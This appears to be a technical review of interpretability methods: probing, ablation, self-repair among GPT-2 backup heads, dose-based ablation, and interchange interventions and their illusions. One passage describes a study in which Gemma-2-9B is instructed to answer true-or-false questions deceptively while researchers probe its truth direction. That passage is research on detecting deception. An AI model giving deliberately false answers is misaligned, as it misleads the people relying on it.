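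In a second experiment, an MLP received 32 bits and had to predict a label that matched the XOR of two of them 90% of the time. The label also matched an easy, linear feature of the other bits, and the researchers varied how often it did so from 50% to 100% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the more reliable XOR.

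Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it had no relation to the label, but they could read the XOR reliably only when the network depended on it. Nonlinear probes did little better. Probes read single bits with about 80% accuracy whether or not the network needed them. If the errors on two such bits were independent, combining the guesses would give the right XOR 68% of the time, so the network had also lost much of the information needed to reconstruct the XOR.

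This result doesn't show that networks discard XORs they have no use for, because the XOR was unreadable before training as well. The redundancy account predicts that an unused XOR would be unreadable here. The probes read a layer of 64 neurons, equivalent to two copies of each of the 32 independently varying bits. By the counting estimate in the section on random layers, all the pairwise XORs are readable only with 528 dimensions, or about 17 copies per bit. The experiment doesn't show what training does to an XOR that a wider or more redundant network would have produced by accident.

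In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) examined why unneeded features weaken. They used a small network that compresses 16 sparse features into four dimensions and then reconstructs them. After training the network to stop reporting one feature, they continued training on the other 15 outputs alone. The unreported feature's contribution could still shrink because it interfered with those outputs, even though the loss did not include the feature's own output. More flexible probes could still detect traces of the feature.

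Training should also weaken an unused XOR, because its interference with other features adds to the error. The added squared error grows roughly as the square of the interference, so an XOR at a tenth of the scale adds about a hundredth as much, and training would remove strong by-products first. An unused XOR that stays strong would need another explanation, such as that it can't be separated from a computation the network does use.

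### When strength is evidence

Salience is more informative when it can be compared with the predicted strength of a by-product. The earlier formulas imply that, in a random ReLU layer, the strength of ab relative to a is about 0.8 times the standard deviation that b contributes to a typical neuron's input, divided by that input's total standard deviation. If b accounts for a tenth of the variance, the by-product should be about a quarter as strong as a. A skip connection that carries a forward unchanged makes the ratio smaller, though several layers in sequence could increase it.

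In this range, XORs that the network uses overlap in strength with incidental ones. In the basic experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the parity has about a third of the easy feature's scale. A pairwise XOR that arose as a by-product could be at least as strong if b supplied a sixth of the variance. Finding an XOR at that strength is therefore almost no evidence about whether the network uses it.

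At layer 12 of the model that Poulis and colleagues studied, truth and its XOR with negation were about equally strong. One random layer would not make the derived feature that strong, whichever of the two it is, so training probably strengthened it. This strength is moderate evidence that the model uses the feature, but GPT-2's dominant directions show that a strong feature is not necessarily used.

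The principal components show only that has_alice⊕has_not was represented more weakly than has_alice or has_not. Comparing its strength with the prediction for a by-product would require its scale relative to has_alice and has_not's share of the inputs to the preceding MLP layers. Nobody appears to have published either number.

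## What ablation shows in a network with redundant parts

Ablation is a more direct test than salience of whether a network uses a part, but its results are hard to interpret when several parts can do the same job. Suppose a behaviour has strength 1 in the intact network, and two components, A and B, contribute to it. The table shows how much of the behaviour remains after each ablation.

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
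|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. An experimenter who tests components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If each supplies half the behaviour, the single losses add up to the joint loss. If both are needed, for example because B works on A's output, each seems responsible for the whole behaviour. As a fraction of the whole behaviour, the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses is 1, 0 and −1 in the three cases. This is the interaction Δ with its sign reversed, calculated for components that are present or absent instead of features that are true or false.

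A null result from a single ablation doesn't show that the network makes no use of a component. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that this weakens a common test of explanations, which checks that removing the important parts does harm and removing the rest does not. The test assumes that removing a part has the same effect whatever else is present. They also describe a 2019 study in which Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 attention heads in BERT, one at a time, and found that most contributed little. Many of those heads may be useless, but the result would be the same if they covered for each other.

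Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that more sensitive measurements of single components don't distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Suppose B is a backup for A. Let q be 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, let b be B's activation, and let the output be q + (1 − q)b. While A is present, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating B has no effect and the derivative of the output with respect to b is zero. The same is true of a component that never affects the output. B differs from such a component only when A is absent, because the output is then b.

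### What each kind of ablation leaves behind

Researchers differ in what they put in place of the part they remove. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, and the two kinds are equally common.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. This removes the difference between true and false statements, but it also removes the constant 4 that later layers normally receive, and the network may never have met an activation of 0 there.
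- Mean ablation sets the activation to its average, 4. Later layers still receive the constant part, though 4 is itself a value that the neuron never takes.
- Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen text. Every replacement is then a normal value, but half of them come from a statement of the same kind and leave the signal intact.

None of the three ablation methods affects copies of the information elsewhere in the network. The methods also disturb later components by different amounts, so two studies that use different methods on the same neuron can produce different estimates of its importance, even if both are done correctly.

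### Self-repair

Most work on self-repair uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The usual measure is a margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this task. They found three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup name movers whose contributions grow when the main three are ablated.

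In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of self-repair to the normalisation before the output, which enlarges the remaining components when removing one shrinks the activation vector. They attributed another part to a few late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

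Gong and colleagues give figures for GPT-2 small that resemble the first row of the opening table. The intact margin is 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the name movers or the backups lowers the margin by about a tenth, and removing both lowers it by half. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 while the name movers are present, but by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 once the name movers are gone.

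### Finding backups by ablating twice

Gong and colleagues propose a search method based on this difference. The experimenter supplies a primary set of heads, here the three name movers. For every other head, the method measures how much ablating it changes the next-token probabilities, both in the intact model and after the primary set has been removed. It then ranks the heads by the second measurement minus the first. The subtraction matters because some heads have large effects in both conditions.

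The method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. This fell to 76% when it used only the effects measured after removal, and the best standard attribution score for the intact model reached 67%. The method also depends on removing the right primary set. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, causing similar damage, the figure was about 40%, which is worse than chance.

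The proof about dormant backups covers only measurements of single components, and relations between components can reveal backups without ablation. In the intact model, ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers reached 93%. But removing the heads this ranking selected had effects less like those of removing the known backups.

To test whether the responses sustain the behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed other heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. These heads could still contribute, but they could no longer respond to the removal. Freezing the eight known backups this way reduced the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's top eight heads, which included four of the known backups, reduced it by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, with a wide spread. The other four heads in the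 top eight therefore probably take part in the repair too.

Outside this circuit the results are weaker. In tests with four primary sets, the ranking correlated with repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, removing the heads the method chose together with the primary heads did more damage than removing random heads. But averaged over model families, an attribution method that used only the intact model did slightly better.

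### Repair as opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components that seem to repair the damage from an ablation were often already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model. In these cases, they seem to repair damage because the ablation removes what they were counteracting, not because they react to the damage.

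Their argument depends on treating ablation as a matter of degree. Take a text and a partner that differs only in whether the statement is true, and let a and a′ be a neuron's activations on the two. With m as their midpoint, setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the pair, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement in the pair. For the neuron that is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, mean ablation is a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of 2 × 4/(3 − 5) = −4 on a true statement and +4 on a false one. Although zero ablation is meant to silence the neuron, it makes the neuron signal "false" on both statements, four times as strongly as it normally does.

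Mean ablation is also less neutral in practice than in this example, because the midpoint varies from pair to pair and a small difference between a and a′ makes the dose large. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. For one name mover in GPT-2 small, 40% of the prompt pairs had doses outside the range from −1 to +1.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They then chose other neurons and directions whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie". At each dose to the core, they replaced the activation of one of these directions with its activation on the partner statement at the matching dose, and measured how far the margin for the correct answer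 fell. This fall is the direction's contribution, E, which is negative if the direction had reduced the margin.

Between doses of −1 and +1, they found that E follows an approximately straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no truth signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, own is about −0.22 and γ about −0.73, averaged over true and false statements. Its contribution is therefore −0.95 in the intact model, −0.22 when the core is neutral, and +0.51 when the core is reversed. Neutralising the core increases the neuron's contribution by 0.73 logits. An ablation study would record that increase as repair, though the neuron has followed the same rule throughout.

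Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes, so they pass on the core's signal and lose their contribution when that signal is lost. Directions whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82).

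The figure of 68 counts all directions that respond to the dose, whether or not the response is linear. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 explained 65–91% of the variance at −½ and +½. A curve through the same three points predicted those results better, with about a sixth of the squared error. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear, though it levels off at larger doses. This is evidence against a sudden switch in these directions, but it doesn't establish an exact law. Most of the slopes are negative, which may only be true of directions selected for their links to words about truth.

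The same team tested GPT-2 small by shifting the outputs of two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (head 6 and head 9 of layer 9), towards their values on a prompt with the names swapped. This change can affect ten heads of the known circuit that lie in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven are known backups. Head 10.7, which earlier work had identified as suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Two heads barely responded. The tenth followed a curve that became nearly straight when the researchers included head 10.7 in the intervention, apparently because the tenth head gets most of its information about the name movers through head 10.7.

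### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that an ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a fixed response that the ablation merely exposes. Much of the evidence fits both descriptions. Suppose the name movers contribute P, and the backups contribute own + γ when the name movers are present and own when they are absent. The loss is then P + γ from removing the name movers, own + γ from removing the backups, and P + own + γ from removing both, so the joint loss exceeds the sum of the other two by −γ. The measured losses of 0.28, 0.30 and 1.30 give P = 1.00, own = 1.02 and γ = −0.72. A fixed response with a negative slope produces the whole excess without any component switching on. However, a straight line fits any two points, and these ablations give only two, with the name movers present and absent, so the losses can't distinguish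 a fixed response from activation.

Intermediate doses are more informative. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and recorded how much the margin fell when they also ablated a backup. The losses were 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. They rise almost evenly, as the dose account predicts, with no sign of a threshold. But each figure is an average over eight heads, and that average could also rise steadily if individual heads switched on at different levels of damage.

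A head with a negative slope can still favour the correct name, however. Head 10.6, Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup, adds 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are ablated, so the name movers' signal reduces its support without reversing it. The 133 heads outside the two groups opposed the correct name on balance before the ablation, when they contributed −0.77 together. Afterwards they contributed +0.39, a gain of 1.16, compared with 1.11 for the eight backups. By this measure, about half of the compensation came from heads that had together opposed the correct name.

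The two papers disagree about head 10.6. Its slope in the dose experiment was −0.012, with a standard error of 0.007, so it hardly responded. This may be because Ahmad and colleagues changed two name movers while Gong and colleagues removed all three, and the remaining one could have been enough to prevent a response. Zeroing the heads may also have produced doses outside the range where Ahmad and colleagues fitted their line. The measurements also differ, since the figures of 0.07 and 0.21 are the head's direct contribution to the logits, whereas the dose experiment includes its effects through later layers.

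An experiment could decide between the accounts by changing all three name movers in small steps, from their normal outputs to the neutral midpoint, and measuring each backup separately in both ways. If the dose account is right, a backup's contribution should change from the first step, in proportion to the damage. If the backup is dormant, its contribution should stay flat until the damage reaches some level. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that barely responds in the intact model but becomes active under ablation would contradict their account, and that their results don't rule out such a component in other settings.

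### Repair in larger and compressed models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response on the same name-copying task. They write the loss of margin as

H = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, R is the reduction in suppression by heads like 10.7, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. When researchers ablated ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, repair amounted to 0.97 logits. R supplied 0.32 of this, B supplied 0.51, and N supplied most of the rest. So the known suppressors account for only a third of the repair. But B may include counterweights that the researchers didn't identify as suppressors, so this split does not refute the dose account.

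They also compared Pythia models of different sizes after similar ablations. To measure how much the responses mattered, they fixed the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model, first only the backup heads and then the suppressor heads as well.

| Pythia model | Contribution lost | Loss of margin | With backups held | With both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
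| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablating heads that contribute 0.80 logits slightly increased the margin. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads were useless or mildly harmful. In the largest model, the margin fell by about two thirds of the ablated heads' contribution. Much of the difference comes from suppression, which was about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the intact 12B model, so ablation had less suppression to release in the larger model.

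A null result is therefore more likely to mislead in a small model, at least on this task. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second family of models, OPT. However, the backups are still active in the 12B model, where freezing them raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. The response in that model involves 34 heads, compared with one in the 1B model, and some of their changes may cancel out. An experimenter who froze only a few backups in a large model could miss most of the response.

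Compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely or removes parts of it to save memory or computation, can hide damage in the same way. When the researchers rounded the weights of the name-copying heads to 4-bit numbers, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model, with some variation in between. When they removed half of the eligible attention heads, repair declined with model size if the removed heads included many that copy names, but not consistently if they chose the heads at random.

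### Joint ablation in Geneformer

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, used joint ablation on Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of gene activity in single cells. The parts removed were sparse-autoencoder features from layers 0, 5 and 11, in eight groups of three. In seven groups, all three features related to the same biological process. Kendiukhov ablated every combination within a group and measured the effect on features in the last layer, using

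ratio = |joint effect| / (sum of the absolute single effects).

The ratio of the joint effect of ablating features to the sum of their individual effects was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three, compared with 1.0 by definition for single features. Kendiukhov interprets the decline as redundancy that deepens as more features are involved, and reports that the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 0.14% of the cases counted.

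But when either of two components is enough on its own, removing both causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, as in the first row of the opening table. A ratio below 1 means that both components are needed. The layers the features are in may explain this ratio. If a feature in layer 0 helps to produce one in layer 5, removing the first already removes much of the second's effect, so removing both adds little. Such features carry overlapping information, but they form a chain in which no part can replace another.

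The ratio can also fall without any overlap. If one feature raises a later feature by 1 and another lowers it by 1, their effects add exactly, but the joint effect is 0 and so is the ratio. The comparison between biological processes doesn't support the redundancy interpretation either. The one group that mixed two processes should have had features with less information in common, yet its ratio was 0.56, slightly below the average for the other seven groups.

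Part of the decline from 0.74 to 0.59 is arithmetic. If each feature has an effect of 1 on its own, these ratios imply joint effects of about 1.5 for two features and 1.8 for three. The ratio falls again if the third feature adds anything less than 0.74. The experiment shows that these features' effects are not independent, but it doesn't show that Geneformer contains spare copies of them.

### Designing an ablation for redundant parts

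To detect components that can replace each other, an experimenter has to remove them together. Testing every combination is impractical even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. With a known primary set of three heads, the method of Gong and colleagues needs only 283 runs to test the other 141. This works when removing the primary set exposes the backups. If three components each suffice for a behaviour and the experimenter removes one, ablating either of the others alone still changes nothing. In general, if m components each suffice, the experimenter must remove m − 1 of them before ablating the last has any effect, so the search has to continue after a first null result.

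Removing more parts also makes unrelated damage more likely. Gong and colleagues found that the model still chose the correct name on 71% of prompts after they removed the name movers and the known backups. When they removed the name movers and eight heads chosen by a standard attribution score instead, this fell to 18%, though none of the eight was a known backup. A large drop in performance is therefore not enough to identify a backup. The experimenter also needs to compare the drop with that from removing the same number of other components whose removal does similar damage elsewhere, and to check how much the ablation disturbs the model on unrelated text.

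The replacement value should remove the difference under study while keeping the activation within its normal range. Testing values between the original and the replacement can show whether the rest of the network responds gradually or suddenly. Repeating the ablation with later components frozen at their original outputs separates the removed part's contribution from the later components' response to its removal. In the 410M Pythia model, freezing them changed the apparent loss from −0.07 to 0.73.

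For a feature such as has_alice⊕has_not, a null result is evidence of disuse only if the ablation removed the feature. A newly trained probe should then fail to read it at every point where later layers could use it. Ablating a few heads or neurons may leave the XOR readable from the others, and ablating enough to erase it may also remove "Alice", "not" and much else. Intervening on the XOR's direction can avoid that damage, because it leaves the components in place and changes only the information they pass on.

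## Interventions that test whether a readable feature is used

To intervene on a feature's direction, an experimenter first has to find it, usually by training a linear probe. The probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the feature, or it can find a direction that the network doesn't use. The intervention itself can also produce an effect that never occurs in the intact network.

### Controls for the probe

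Marks's probes in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* had 5,120 dimensions and only 2,400 training texts, so they could have fitted almost any labelling, and only their accuracy on held-out texts is informative. But a probe can also do well on held-out texts by memorising something they share with the training texts, such as individual words. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*. Each word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

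Hewitt and Liang found that popular part-of-speech probes were not selective when applied to ELMo, an early language model. Probes on ELMo's second layer were about as accurate as probes on a baseline of random representations but much more selective, so the similar accuracy does not show that training contributed nothing.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for always giving a word the same label, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. In real language, a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

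A good control leaves the suspected shortcut intact and randomises everything else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to distinguish successful hidden states from failed ones, and could have done so partly by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so each position kept its success rate. The real probes still outperformed the control, with an AUROC that was higher by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

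Random labels for words can't test has_alice⊕has_not in this way. If each combination of name and negation gets a random label, the labels form one of the sixteen Boolean functions of the two features. Two of those functions are the XOR and its negation, and for them memorising the combinations is the same task as reading the XOR.

An untrained network is a useful control for whether training made a feature readable, as in Marks's experiment with shuffled weights. But a feature can pass all of these controls without affecting the network's output.

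### Removing the feature

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. If a model predicts words just as well without information about parts of speech, it probably doesn't need that information. In the paper's experiments, high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property for its predictions.

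The erasure has to remove the feature completely and leave other information intact, which is hard when the feature is redundant. Even a complete erasure of an XOR, a⊕b, can seem to have no effect, because a later layer may compute it again from a and b if those remain.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's output. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe was the general truth direction found by Bürger and colleagues' method. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how much a small change in each feature would affect the margin between "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared only 22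 features, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

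The table compares sets of 16 features. The "learned mask" selects features by how much they contribute to the probe's output, which depends on both how active they are and how closely they align with the probe's direction.

| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
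| Sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than these results support. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the model depends on that direction. Applying the learned mask flipped nearly as many, although the researchers chose its features only for their effect on the probe. The probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features matter, but weights and activity together are a fairly good one.

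The flips also didn't make the model's answers more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, with 86 answers changing from "True" to "False" and only 4 changing the other way. The ablation apparently removed evidence that favoured answering "True".

Measuring sensitivity to small changes takes little compute, because one gradient calculation covers every direction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used gradients to follow 12 properties, such as part of speech, through the training of two Pythia models. They measured how strongly the gradient of the prediction loss was concentrated on each property's directions, relative to a control task. For several properties, this concentration peaked early and then fell, while readability rose and levelled off. A feature can therefore stay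 readable after the loss has become less sensitive to it. But gradients only measure sensitivity to small changes, and ablating the features that Tiwari and colleagues chose by gradient alone had little effect.

### Exchanging the feature's value

Removal shows that a network needs something along a direction, but not what it uses it for. An interchange test makes a more specific prediction. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then gives the base activation the source's value along a direction v of length 1:

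h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

If the network uses the direction v to represent a feature, replacing the base input's component along v with the source's should change the output as if the base input had the source's value of that feature. Doan and colleagues tested the XOR of two negations by interchanging 64 directions at once.

An experimenter can also swap a token's whole activation, which doesn't require finding a direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count the objects in an image. The network has one token for each patch of the image, plus a CLS token that gathers information for the final answer. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

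| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does exchanging the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

In one experiment, researchers replaced an object's token in a one-object image with the same object's token from a two-object image. Doing this in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the object was identical in both images. So the token carried some information about the rest of the image, even though probes could not read the count from it accurately.

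Exchanging a whole token can change the answer even when a probe cannot read the exact count from it, because the exchange transfers everything the token contains. With three or four objects, an exchange often moved the answer towards the source's count without reaching it, as one would expect if the token carried only a rough count. The probes' low accuracy on held-out images may also partly reflect overfitting, since they were trained on only 750 images with 768 dimensions.

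The object tokens in the final layers hold readable information that has no use. After the last attention layer, nothing can pass from them to the CLS token, so a count stored in the object tokens cannot affect the answer.

The result for the CLS token in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the object tokens into it. If so, later layers could overwrite the exchanged count with the original one. As with other redundant copies, the lack of an effect doesn't show that the network ignores the count already in the CLS token.

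### When the probe finds the wrong direction

A network can use a feature and still not respond to an interchange along the probe's direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how this happens with regression probes, which predict a number instead of a true-or-false label.

Let f_j be the target for input j, and let z_j be the activation's coordinate along one principal component, both with their means subtracted. Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so the probe's weight on each component can be calculated separately. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on squared weights, chooses the w that minimises

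Σ_j (w·z_j − f_j)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = cov(z, f) / (σ_z² + λ/n),

where n is the number of inputs and σ_z² is the variance along the component. Ordinary regression is the case λ = 0.

Even if a component has no real relation to the target, its sample covariance with the target will typically be about σ_zσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Ordinary regression divides this by σ_z², which gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√n). This weight grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks.

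For example, in an ordinary regression on 8,000 inputs with a target standard deviation of 1, a meaningless component with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets only 0.25, so the fitted direction lies mainly along the meaningless component. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, the weights become about 0.0001 and 0.19, and the direction lies mainly along the informative component.

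Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses a person's birth year when probes can read it from the model's activations. They trained the probes on 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, reading layer 8 at the last token of each name, where activations have 4,096 dimensions. They then swapped values between people and measured the squared difference between the decade the model predicted and the source person's decade. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a third direction to make these swaps succeed.

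| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after interchange | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The ordinary probe had the best fit, but intervening along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The directions found by ridge regression and DAS roughly halved that error. The typical miss, which is the square root of the error, fell only from 3.7 decades to 2.7 and 2.5, so neither direction gives full control over the model's answer.

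The ordinary probe spread its weight over many components, which might have had an effect together. To check, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the space of the 100 components with the largest weights, and found no direction there that changed the answer. Ridge regression put little weight on the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so it did not succeed just by choosing the directions with the most variance.

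Testing on held-out data would have revealed the problem with the ordinary probe in Llama-2-7B, because its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the ordinary probe read its target about ten times more accurately than ridge regression on held-out data, and intervening with it still had no effect. This second case is extreme because over 90% of the probe's squared weight was on one component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error.

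The theory covers regression, but probes for true-or-false features usually use logistic regression. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar instability in a logistic truth probe. As they strengthened the penalty, the probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the number of autoencoder features from the unpenalised probe's top 30 by weight that remained in the top 30 fell to 23, then 18, then 4. Training accuracy was therefore almost no help in deciding which features the probe should rely on.

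This matters for XORs because they are often faint, and because Marks had fewer texts than dimensions, so infinitely many directions fit the training labels perfectly. An interchange along one of these directions may have no effect even if the model uses the XOR along another.

A very strong penalty gives a more predictable direction, because the weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the target as λ grows. For an XOR on balanced data, that covariance points either along the interaction vector Δ or directly opposite to it. But Δ may lie partly along the effects of a and b, so an interchange along it can change those features too.

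### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also make an unused direction look used. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a small network that copies its input x. Its hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

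Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Direction exchanged | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Midway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction gives a perfect result although it doesn't involve h₃. Its h₁ part detects the difference between the inputs, and the interchange then also moves the activation along h₂, which affects the output. Removal has the same flaw, since setting the activation's component along this direction to zero gives (½, −½, 1) and an output of 0, as if the network had lost its input.

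Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task, where the feature was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and the name mover heads in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP, which sits between them, seems to contribute little. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so its activations can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without changing its output.

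DAS nevertheless found a direction in this layer where an interchange reduced the margin for the correct name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. Exchanging the layer's whole activation slightly increased the margin. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction doesn't show that training gave the layer a role in the task.

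In the residual stream after layer 8, by contrast, DAS found a direction that reduced the margin by 140.7%, so the model on average favored the wrong name. Removing the part of this direction that the name movers can't read still left a reduction of 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They also argue that testing a direction by dropping its ineffective part rejects genuine directions. In the copying network, only a direction's component along (0, 2, 1) can affect the output. When Wu and colleagues kept just that component of h₃, the interchange produced only 20% of the expected change.

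Their calculation leaves the remaining component shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, the interchange along h₃ keeps its full effect, contrary to a footnote in the reply, but so does the interchange along the misleading direction, because both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. The test therefore can't identify the genuine direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the effective part of the layer has up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

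Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-2 evidence because the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% in the margin, although the model's choice stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that supplies half the necessary change is important.

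The two groups largely agree on where the information is. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, interchanges in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the predicted answer 70% of the time, but those in the MLP layer did so only 4% of the time. Interchanges on single attention heads in layer 8 never succeeded, although interchanges on the layer's combined attention output succeeded 48% of the time.

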